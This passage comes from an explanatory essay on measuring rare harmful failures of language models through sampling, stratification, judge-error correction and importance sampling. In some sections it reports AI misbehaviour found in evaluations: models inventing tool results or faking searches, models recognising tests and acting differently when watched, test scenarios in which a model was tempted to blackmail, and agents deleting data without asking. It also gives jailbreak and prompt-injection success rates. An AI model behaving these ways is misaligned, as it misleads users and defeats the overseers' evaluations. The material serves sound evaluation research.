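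A suite built from old failures also exaggerates how much the next model improves on the old one. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of prompts, independently of each other, and the company collects only prompts on which the first one always fails. The first model will fail on all of the collected prompts and the second on about 1% of them, although users would find the two equally unreliable. Real models share many weaknesses, so the bias is usually smaller than this.

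OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, warns readers about this effect. One of its tests uses jailbreaks that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models, so the report says to expect lower scores from those earlier models. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. Fresh attacks like these test a repair better than the prompts that led to it. To learn how reliable the repaired system is for ordinary users, the company needs new random samples from real use.

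### Accidents and attacks

For accidental harm, the right weight for a test input is how often it comes up in use. Someone who asks about two medicines isn't trying to make the model fail, so the number of people harmed depends on how often such questions come up and how often the answers are wrong. Frankl and colleagues' rules apply directly here if the failures are about equally serious.

Their analysis measures a failure's importance only by its frequency, though they note that testers could apply it separately to each level of severity. Suppose one failure happens once in 10,000 prompts, and another happens once in 10 million but does a thousand times as much damage, so that the expected damage from each is the same. The company's 10,000 random tests will find the first with probability 0.63 and the second with probability 0.001. If the company can define a stratum in which the second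 failure happens once in 1,000 prompts, 5,000 tests in that stratum will find it with probability 0.99.

Like Hamlet and Taylor, Frankl and colleagues saw targeted tests as the only hope of removing very rare failures. But they warned that the tester may target the wrong places and find nothing, or find only failures too rare to matter. They also warned that even if targeted testing makes a system extremely reliable, it can't demonstrate that reliability. Only random tests drawn from real use could do so, and the number required would be infeasible.

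Test inputs need different weights when people may try to cause harm deliberately. Suppose a certain trick gets past the model's safeguards once in 200 attempts, and ordinary users write anything like it once in 50 million prompts. Testing prompts drawn at random from the log will almost never reveal the weakness. An attacker using the trick needs 200 attempts on average, which a program can make in minutes. The trick's share of the log mainly reflects how few people know about it, and could rise a thousandfold in a day if somebody posts it online.

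The relevant rate is therefore the chance that a determined attacker succeeds within a realistic number of attempts. OpenAI scores some of its tests this way: attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, measured how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

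These figures depend on the attackers' skill, just as a sample from a log depends on whose use was logged. A better attacker may find a region that the test attackers missed. Real logs are useful against malicious use because they record the tricks people are already trying, but they are a poor guide to new ones.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers who have logs can test a new model on the deployment distribution before they release it. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their method has four steps:

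1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations, after removing identifying details, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model as a judge to count the known kinds.
4. After release, apply the same judge to real traffic and compare the rates.

This is random testing in the classical sense, with one fresh response per input. Because the sample is drawn from messages, people who write more have more weight in it. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

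The study covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real rates. These are some of the results, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
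| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the worst error for this model, mainly because the replay didn't reproduce ChatGPT's working environment closely enough. Williams and colleagues calculate that without such differences in environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so changes in what users asked affected the forecasts much less.

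Over three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replay. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 categories, and for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half. Its advantage is in predicting changes, which are what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

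The choice of distribution matters even when all the prompts come from real conversations. OpenAI took its "Challenging Prompts" from real conversations in which earlier models had responded badly. Among 13 cases in which the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the Challenging Prompts in 7. For example, the real rate of help with violent wrongdoing fell by more than a third between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts rose from 2.1% to 2.9%.

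OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers seldom have access to private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Forecasts from a uniform random sample of 100,000 conversations were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time. An old sample of real use is a rough but usable substitute for private logs, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

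### Whether models recognise the tests

A model is also less likely to recognise a replayed conversation as a test. Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would with a real user, and an OpenAI post from March 2026 says that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete conversations were tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and 98.9% to 100% of conversations from traditional evaluations, depending on the group. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests involved schoolwork or users trying out what the model could do.

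Convincing replays are harder to make for agents, because they must also imitate the files and online services that agents use. For the GPT-6 Astra report, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent, and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. Astra took seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 tasks (0.063%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 73 (0.135%). But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

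Astra may therefore have done better partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When OpenAI set aside every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, as Anthropic reports Mythos 5 sometimes does. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, although the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

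A model's ability to recognise tests is most troublesome for the catastrophic failures that need targeted tests, because testers usually have to invent the situations. Anthropic withheld full results from one such suite, which tempted Claude Haiku 4.5 to commit blackmail or attempt murder. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic wasn't confident that it would behave the same way in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

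Testers can avoid some of this by oversampling from the log instead of inventing prompts. OpenAI searched past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and found that conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as usual to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. This is a weak concentration compared with the company's medicines stratum, but the sample contains only real conversations.

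## Measuring how often harm occurs

Once the engineers have an example of the dangerous advice, the executive still needs to know how often users will get it. Suppose the company divides its log of a day's million prompts into two strata. Stratum A holds the 10,000 prompts about combining medicines (1% of the log), and the model fails on 1 in 100 of them. Stratum B holds the other 990,000 prompts, and the model fails on 1 in 100,000 of them. The model therefore gives about 100 bad answers a day in A and 10 in B, so θ, the failure rate across the whole log, is about 1.1 in 10,000. The company knows the sizes of the strata but not their failure rates, and it can run 10,000 tests.

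### Weighting the results

To estimate the overall rate from a stratified sample, the tester works out the failure rate in each stratum and averages these rates in proportion to the strata's sizes:

estimate of θ = Σ p_i f_i / n_i

Here f_i is the number of failures among the n_i tests in stratum i. On average, f_i / n_i equals θ_i for any n_i ≥ 1, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every stratum gets at least one test.

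With equal quotas, the company runs 5,000 tests in each stratum and expects 50 failures in A and 0.05 in B. Each failure in A represents 2 of the day's prompts (10,000 / 5,000), and each failure in B represents 198. If the company ignores these weights and divides all its failures by all its tests, it gets a rate of 0.5%, about 45 times the true rate. The executive would then expect 5,000 bad answers a day instead of 110.

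An unweighted average can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model fails on 1 in 200 prompts in A and 1 in 5,000 in B. Its unweighted rate is 0.26%, so it looks about twice as safe as the first model, but in use it would give about 248 bad answers a day, more than twice as many as the first.

The shares p_i have to match the use being estimated, because any error in them leads to an error in the estimate. If medicines prompts made up 2% of real use instead of the assumed 1%, the company's estimate would be about half the true rate.

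Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses weighted estimates to measure rare harms every day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that went to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with its views and with a risk score from the site's safety models. The estimate then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so the risk scores affect the precision of the result but don't bias it. Pinterest also adds a small constant to every score, because no weight can make up for an item that had no chance of selection. (Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues use, applies the same kind of correction to a model's individual responses.)

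### Neyman allocation

The weighted estimate is right on average, but single runs scatter around the true rate. For independent draws the variance is

variance = Σ p_i² S_i² / n_i, with S_i² = θ_i(1 − θ_i)

S_i is the standard deviation of one test in stratum i, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The allocation that minimises this variance follows from asking how much one more test would help. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that a further test in stratum i lowers the variance by p_i² S_i² / (n_i(n_i + 1)). If the reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, the tester should move tests towards it. At the best allocation the reductions are practically equal, which happens when n_i is proportional to p_i S_i:

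n_i = n × p_i S_i / Σ p_j S_j

Jerzy Neyman published this rule, now called Neyman allocation, in 1934. If tests cost more in some strata than in others, the rule also divides each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per test.

For rare failures, S_i is very close to the square root of θ_i, so a stratum that fails 100 times as often as another of the same size gets only ten times as many tests. To find a single failure, a tester would put every test into the worst stratum. Measuring the rate also requires testing B, because even a tiny failure rate there applies to 99% of the traffic.

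The table gives the company's results at a million prompts a day. The true figure is 110 bad answers per day, and the standard error is in the same unit.

| Allocation | Tests in A | Tests in B | Standard error | Variance, relative to random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 100 | about 9,900 | 105 | 1 |
| Proportional | 100 | 9,900 | 104 | 0.99 |
| Equal quotas, weighted | 5,000 | 5,000 | 46 | 0.20 |
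| Neyman | 2,412 | 7,588 | 41 | 0.15 |

Proportional allocation cuts the variance by about 1%. The saving is V / n, where V is the variance between strata that also limited its gain in detection. Neyman allocation cuts the variance by a factor of about 6.5, so random testing would need about 65,000 tests to be as precise. Equal quotas are nearly as precise as Neyman allocation in this example because they give A half the tests, which is not very far from its ideal share of 24%.

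A standard error of 41 is still a misleading guide to the results the company will get. Under Neyman allocation, it expects only 0.08 failures in B. In 93% of runs it finds none there, and its estimate is around 100 a day. In nearly all the others it finds one, which adds 130 to the estimate. The usual interval of two standard errors either side relies on estimates being scattered symmetrically, and these are not. A company that calculated its standard error from the test results would also usually put B's contribution to that error at zero.

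### Active testing

The rule needs the standard deviations S_i, which depend on the failure rates that the company is trying to measure. Active testing gets round this with cheap signals that help choose which answers to check. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, take the signals from a surrogate, a smaller model that is cheap to run:

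1. The surrogate answers every question in the test set ten times.
2. Questions on which its ten answers all agree in meaning form one stratum. The rest go into four strata of equal size, according to how much the answers disagree.
3. The surrogate's average level of agreement in each stratum gives a stand-in for S_i, which sets the allocation.
4. Experts check the larger model's answers to a random sample from each stratum, and the weighted formula gives the estimate.

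On four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer expert labels than uniform random sampling for the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. In one experiment Liu and colleagues kept the strata fixed and changed only the allocation. These are the mean squared errors, as percentages of the error from uniform sampling, averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 labels:

| Allocation | Error, relative to uniform sampling |
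|---|---|
| Equal quotas | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Approximate Neyman | 83.7% |
| Neyman with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Differences of about a point mean little. At 100 labels, approximate Neyman had a lower error than the version with the true standard deviations (80.7% against 85.7%), but that difference must be mostly chance. The gap between approximate Neyman and the two rules that ignore variance is fairly consistent.

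All four benchmarks measured capability, such as academic knowledge and reading images, and had answers a program could check. Wrong answers are far more common on these benchmarks than rare harms are in use, and the method reflects this. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation so that no stratum gets too few labels. Since S_i can't exceed 0.5, this keeps the allocation fairly close to proportional. If the company knew its failure rates and added the same constant, stratum A would get 113 tests instead of 2,412, and the variance would fall by only 11%. A tester of rare harms would need a much smaller constant, and would then rely more on accurate estimates.

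### Badly estimated variances

Suppose the 100 bad answers a day all come from B, from people who ask the model to shorten a relative's medication notes, but the company is so sure that B is safe that it runs 9,900 tests in A and only 100 in B. There is a 99% chance that all 100 tests in B will pass and the company will report a rate of zero. In the remaining 1% of runs, it will usually see one failure, give it a weight of 9,900 and report 9,900 bad answers a day. The estimate is still right on average, but any single run will be far from the true figure of 100.

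Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) found a milder case of this in real data in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They measured an image-recognition model's accuracy, grouping the pictures into ten strata by how likely the model was to be right, as predicted from its own confidence or a stronger model's. With correct standard deviations, Neyman allocation is always at least as precise as proportional allocation, which is always at least as precise as random sampling. With estimated standard deviations, Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than both. On the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, it gave too few labels to the stratum where predicted accuracy was close to 100%, because the results there varied considerably despite that prediction.

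Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only when the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that the model is right about 90% of the time on pictures with a predicted accuracy of 90%. On one set of pictures, proportional allocation was about ten times as precise as random sampling, because the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The company gains less from proportional allocation. For a similar gain, it would need strata in which nearly every prompt fails.

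Testers can also estimate the standard deviations from a pilot, a small first round of tests in each stratum. A small pilot often finds no failures in a stratum, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and that stratum gets no more tests under a simple Neyman rule. Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with failure rates from 2% to 35% and budgets of 100 to 2,000 tests. Always testing the stratum with the largest estimated benefit gave a mean squared error 5 to 79 times that of true Neyman allocation. Equal quotas gave an error at most 1.5 times that of true Neyman allocation, so in these simulations they worked better than relying on a tiny pilot.

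Their own method, TS-Neyman, learns how to allocate tests during sampling and accounts for uncertainty about each stratum's variance. (TS stands for Thompson sampling, a standard way of making choices while learning about the options.) After the pilot, it keeps a range of plausible variances for each stratum. Before every test, it picks one value at random from each range, calculates where a test would help most if those values were true, and runs the test there. A stratum with few tests has a wide range, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets another test even if it has shown no failures.

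In the simulation, TS-Neyman's error stayed within about 15% of the ideal allocation's. Morikawa and colleagues also replayed the method on real online comments, grouped by how confidently a text classifier had sorted them. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the least confident fifth, TS-Neyman gave 695, and the simple rule gave 1,506. The lowest error rate in either experiment was about 2%. A stratum with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can go thousands of tests without a failure, so the number of tests it gets would depend largely on the variance that the method assumes at the start.

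A simpler remedy, used in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), is to add half a failure to each stratum's failure count and one test to its pilot of ten. If all ten tests pass, the estimated failure rate is then 0.5 / 11, or 4.5%, instead of zero. When every stratum passes its pilot, they all get the same estimated standard deviation, so the remaining tests are divided in proportion to the strata's sizes. The company would nearly always get this allocation, because ten tests in A all pass with probability 0.90. It would lose the benefit of Neyman allocation but avoid the worst mistakes.

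Relying on a judge's confidence can cause the same problem. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) studied how to choose which prompts humans should check when an update may have changed a model's accuracy. Neyman allocation seldom picks prompts on which the judge is confident, so when a human does find a mistake on one of them, it gets an enormous weight. In their experiments, Neyman allocation needed more labels with a judge that was right 99.9% of the time than with one that was right 93.3% of the time. Their own design gives each prompt a minimum chance of selection, which is higher the further the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

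For the company, a mixed allocation provides a similar minimum. If it keeps a share λ of its tests proportional, every n_i is at least λ n p_i, and the variance formula then gives

variance ≤ (random testing's variance) / λ

If half the tests are allocated in proportion to the log, the variance can be at most double that of random testing, however wrong the estimates are. If the estimates are right, the variance is only a little higher than with Neyman's rule alone. Allocating 5,000 tests in proportion to the log and 5,000 by Neyman's rule gives A 1,256 tests, and the variance is still 5.8 times lower than with random testing. Morikawa and colleagues also advise a minimum number of tests per stratum, because an allocation that is best for the overall average may leave small groups of users with hardly any tests.

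### When every test passes

If no test fails, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. For n random tests that all pass, Chen and colleagues give the exact upper bound at confidence 1 − α as 1 − α^(1/n). This is about 3 / n at 95% confidence (the rule of three) and about 4.6 / n at 99%. Hamlet and Taylor used this bound to show that a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests drawn from real use to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One passing test in each of 100 strata gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. They added that choosing the strata cleverly does not narrow this gap.

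Their figure assumes that the stratified test is about as good as a random one, and with uneven quotas it can be much worse. Write q_i for stratum i's share of the tests, as before. If all the tests pass, the company can be 95% confident that

θ ≤ (3 / n) × the largest value of p_i / q_i

If θ were higher, the expected number of failures, n Σ q_i θ_i, would be greater than 3, so the chance of seeing none would be below 5%.

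With equal quotas over 20 strata, the merged stratum of writing, editing and general knowledge held 60% of the prompts but got 5% of the tests. Its ratio of prompt share to test share, 12, is the largest of any stratum, so 10,000 passing tests rule out only overall failure rates above 36 in 10,000, or 3,600 bad answers a day, compared with 300 for random tests. The quotas do support a stronger claim about medicines alone, since 500 passing tests put the failure rate there below 6 in 1,000, while the 100 tests of a proportional sample put it below only 3 in 100.

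Proportional allocation makes every ratio equal to 1, the smallest possible value for the largest ratio, so it is the best choice for a company that expects a clean result and wants the strongest possible claim about the overall rate. A company that expects failures and wants to estimate their rate precisely should lean towards Neyman allocation. The two aims need not conflict much. With the 2,412 and 7,588 tests in the earlier example, the largest ratio is 1.3, so a clean result would still put θ below 3.9 in 10,000.

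### Weighting by severity

So far every failure has counted equally, though a dangerous combination of medicines does more damage than a rude reply. Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos (1993), in *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing*, extended Thayer's reliability model to include the cost of errors. They compared random and partition testing by the upper bound each could put on the expected cost. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, when no test fails, the best allocation gives each stratum tests in proportion to its share of the inputs multiplied by the cost of a failure there:

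n_i proportional to c_i p_i

The rule follows from the bound above. Multiplying each stratum's failure rate by the harm a failure there causes, c_i, changes the ratio p_i / q_i to c_i p_i / q_i, and the largest of these ratios is smallest when they are all equal. If all failures cause equal harm, the rule becomes proportional allocation.

Suppose the company decides that a bad answer about medicines is 100 times as harmful as a failure in B. It should then run 5,025 tests in A and 4,975 in B. If all of them pass, the expected damage is below the equivalent of about 600 failures in B a day. Under proportional allocation the bound would be 30,000, because 100 passing tests in A can't rule out 300 bad answers about medicines a day.

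When the company expects to see failures, the same reasoning changes Neyman's rule so that tests are allocated in proportion to c_i p_i S_i. Severity then affects the allocation more than frequency does. A stratum whose failures are 100 times as severe gets 100 times as many tests as another of the same size, while one whose failures are 100 times as frequent gets only ten times as many. The severity values, c_i, are the least certain numbers because they rest on judgement and one stratum may contain both trivial and fatal failures. The company can at least report each stratum's failure rate separately, so that readers who disagree with its severity values can apply their own.

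### Errors by the judge

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless responses raises about ten false alarms for every real failure, which makes the measured rate about eleven times the true rate. Missed failures matter less at such low rates. Dobi and colleagues point out that they can lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, while the relative error from false alarms grows as failures get rarer.

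Commonly used judges raise many more false alarms than that. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them on the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses as harmful. The judges' estimates of how often the attack succeeded against a given model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The last column below applies the error rates of four of the judges to a model that fails once in 10,000 responses.

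| Judge | Harmful responses missed, of 48 | Harmless responses flagged, of 992 | False alarms per real failure at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 200 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 270 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 450 |

The labels came from one person, and ordinary prompts probably produce fewer borderline responses than these did, so the last column is likely too high for the company's log. Even a tenth of those false alarms would far outnumber the real failures.

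The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the formula for the observed rate:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless responses that it flags. The correction works well when f is small compared with θ, or when the tester knows f very precisely. Neither is true for the company. If f is 0.1%, the company would have to check about 400,000 harmless responses by hand to estimate it with a standard error of 0.00005 (half of θ), which is forty times the number of tests.

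Correcting for judge error can give impossible rates when there are too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated how often the judge erred in one direction from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their task, takes a more cautious approach. Its main results are the uncorrected rate and a lower bound that counts only violations a program can verify. It uses the corrected rate only to check how much judge error might matter.

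For rare failures, it is usually better to have people check every flagged response. In 10,000 random tests, a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags about 11 responses, which people can check quickly. In a stratified sample, flags from lightly sampled strata need the most care because each represents many prompts. Under Neyman allocation, the judge would produce about eight false positives in stratum B, each representing 130 prompts. If nobody checked them, they would add about 1,000 bad answers a day to the estimate, when the true figure is 110.

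Checking the flags doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one set of conversations the judge reported no failures, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result without human labels. If the company knows that its judge catches a share r of real failures, it can divide the upper bound on the failure rate by r. If r is one in five, 10,000 random tests without a flag give an upper bound of 15 in 10,000 instead of 3. To measure r, the company needs a collection of real failures to test the judge on, and oversampling stratum A is the quickest way to get one.

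## Rare responses to ordinary prompts

A prompt can fail on one try and pass on the next, so a company that plans to test 10,000 responses can either run 10,000 prompts once each or run fewer prompts several times each. Suppose the medicines prompts make up 1% of the log, each gets dangerous advice one time in 100, and no other prompt ever does. The overall failure rate θ is still 1 in 10,000.

### Many prompts or many answers

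Write x for the failure probability of a single prompt. Test results vary for two reasons: the sample may contain more or fewer prompts that can fail, and those prompts may or may not fail on a given try. The first source of variation is σ²_between, the variance of x across prompts. The second is σ²_within, the average of x(1 − x). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines them with the law of total variance. If the tester draws m prompts at random, takes r responses to each and averages the results, the estimate of θ has

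variance = (σ²_between + σ²_within / r) / m

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt term of the variance, while sampling more prompts reduces both terms. With m prompts and r responses to each, for a fixed total of n = m × r responses, the variance is (r σ²_between + σ²_within) / n, which is smallest when r is 1.

The same choice gives the best chance of detection. All r responses to a prompt pass with probability (1 − x)^r, so the two ways of spending the budget have these miss probabilities:

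m prompts, r responses each: (average of (1 − x)^r)^m

m × r prompts, one response each: (average of (1 − x))^(m × r)

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to the power r is a convex function, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. Repeating prompts therefore never lowers the miss probability, and it makes no difference only if every prompt has the same x. (Proportional allocation owes its guarantee to the same inequality, applied to the logarithm.)

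The expected number of failures is 1 however the company divides its 10,000 responses. But a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none about medicines, and repeating those prompts would then never reveal the problem. The table also gives the results if the failures came from 100 prompts that fail every time.

| Prompts × responses to each | Miss probability, 1% of prompts fail 1 time in 100 | Standard error, same case (bad answers a day) | Miss probability, 100 prompts always fail |
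|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.368 | 100 | 0.368 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 0.384 | 104 | 0.905 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.529 | 141 | 0.990 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.904 | 330 | 0.999 |

Running each prompt a few times loses little precision when failures are spread thinly across many prompts, because the variance within prompts (σ²_within) is then 100 times the variance between them (σ²_between). If the same prompts fail every time, all the variance is between prompts, so repeats add no information.

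Miller warns against treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent tests. With 100 prompts and 100 responses to each, assuming independence gives a standard error of 100 bad answers a day. The correct standard error is 141 if the failures are spread thinly across prompts and 1,000 if the same prompts always fail.

Tests of ability look more like the second case. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed on 80% of the problems. For the median model, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge,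 to differences between questions.

Testers sometimes reduce the variation between responses to the same prompt by making the model choose its most likely next word more often. Miller advises against this unless they want to study the model at that setting, because it changes the behaviour they are measuring. It can also hide rare failures.

### When prompts are expensive

The case for one response per prompt assumes that prompts are free. A prompt from the company's log nearly is, but one that a pharmacist has to write may cost as much as 100 responses. If a prompt costs c_p and a response costs c_r, the variance for a given budget is smallest at the number of repeats that Zhou and colleagues give:

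r = √(σ²_within c_p / (σ²_between c_r))

Sampling more responses to the same programming problem becomes worthwhile once adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of generating a response. The threshold is only 0.01 times for the company's failures, which are spread thinly across prompts.

Suppose the company can spend the equivalent of 20,000 responses on prompts from the pharmacist, which have the same mix of topics as the log. If it buys 198 prompts and asks each once, the miss probability is 0.98. If it buys 100 and asks each 100 times, the miss probability falls to 0.53. The formula gives 100 repeats, which is close to the best number for detection, about 114.

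If the failures came from prompts that fail every time, the plan with repeats would do slightly worse, at 0.99. The company can find out which case it is in by rerunning prompts that it has already caught. Suppose prompts caught by single random responses fail again at an average rate a. The chance of catching a prompt is proportional to x, so a equals the average of x² divided by θ, which gives

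σ²_between = θ(a − θ) and σ²_within = θ(1 − a)

At these prices, the company should use about 100 repeats if caught prompts fail again one time in 100, and about three if they fail again nine times in ten. One caught prompt gives only a rough estimate of a, but even that can distinguish these two cases.

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, give another reason to include a few repeats. Suppose a tester plans five runs of each of 880 programming tasks but can do only 1,100 runs in total. One run per task may give exactly the right score, but the tester cannot tell whether the other four runs would agree. Cheng and colleagues use the remaining 220 runs for second attempts at randomly chosen tasks, then calculate the confidence interval from the disagreements between first and second attempts. In 15 of 16 model configurations, this interval was narrower on average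 than one from uniform random sampling, with a median reduction of 31%. The interval applies to the score on those 880 tasks, so a company that wants to generalise to other prompts must still allow for variation between prompts.

### Importance sampling

Repeatedly sampling a model's responses to the same prompt is an impractical way to estimate the probability of a very rare failure. A thousand responses would almost certainly all be harmless whether that probability were one in 10 billion or a billion times smaller. Importance sampling instead draws responses from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two distributions.

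Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested importance sampling on language models in 2024, in a deliberately simple setting. The behaviour was a single output token (a word or part of one). They drew prompts from formally specified distributions, and the model always chose the most likely token, so only the prompts were random. Pernice and Aranguri report in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that importance sampling was the best of the methods Wu and Hilton compared.

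For whole responses to one prompt, the method has four steps:

1. Choose a proposal, a second model that gives failing responses more often than the model under test.
2. Draw k responses from the proposal and have the judge mark the failures.
3. For each failing response y, calculate the weight p(y) / q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the tested model and q(y) its probability under the proposal.
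4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

This is unequal allocation without fixed strata. The weight p(y) / q(y) corresponds to the ratio p_i / q_i in a stratified sample, with each possible response treated as its own stratum.

Suppose the company's model answers a certain prompt dangerously once in 10,000 tries, and the proposal does so half the time. If the proposal also produces the different dangerous answers in the same relative proportions as the model, each dangerous answer has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 100 draws the company sees about 50 failures, and its estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, with a standard error of 0.00001. Plain sampling would need about a million responses to be as precise.

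Real savings are smaller because the proportions are never exactly right, so the weights vary. Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of five models as proposals and compared 1,000 weighted responses per request with 10,000 plain ones. The two estimates generally agreed, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. It also worked on ordinary but leading questions that could prompt models to flatter the user or invent facts.

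The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain responses had shown no failure, so nothing confirms the smallest estimates, some of which were below one in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but outside red-teamers usually don't.

### A confident underestimate

Importance sampling is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every failing response that the tested model can. Suppose half the dangerous answers to the company's prompt recommend the combination, and the other half merely leave out a warning. The proposal recommends the combination in half its responses but never leaves out a warning.

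The outright recommendations have a probability of 0.00005 under the tested model, so each gets a weight of 0.0001. With 1,000 draws, the company sees about 500 failures and reports a rate of 5 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.7 to 5.3. The true rate is 10 in 100,000, so more draws would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The 500 failures also make the result look reliable.

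The result is hardly better if the proposal omits the warning once in a million responses. The estimate is then unbiased in theory, but 999 runs in 1,000 still give about half the true rate. In the remaining run, a single response without the warning gets a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to 5%, which is 500 times the true rate.

Mixing in responses from the tested model limits the damage, as the proportional part of a mixed allocation does. If each response is equally likely to come from the tested model or the proposal, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling. But about 500 plain responses would have only a 2.5% chance of including a missing warning, so most runs would still report half the true rate. If the company suspects a gap in the proposal, it should also report the result from the plain responses alone. If all 500 pass, that result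 rules out only rates above 6 in 1,000.

Angell and colleagues mix the two models at each token instead of choosing one for the whole response. Every response that the tested model can give is still possible, so the estimate is unbiased. However, the upper limit on the weights is too large to be useful, because the limits for each token multiply together. With an even mixture, the limit is 2 for one token and 2^100 for a hundred.

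### Cheap samplers and faithful ones

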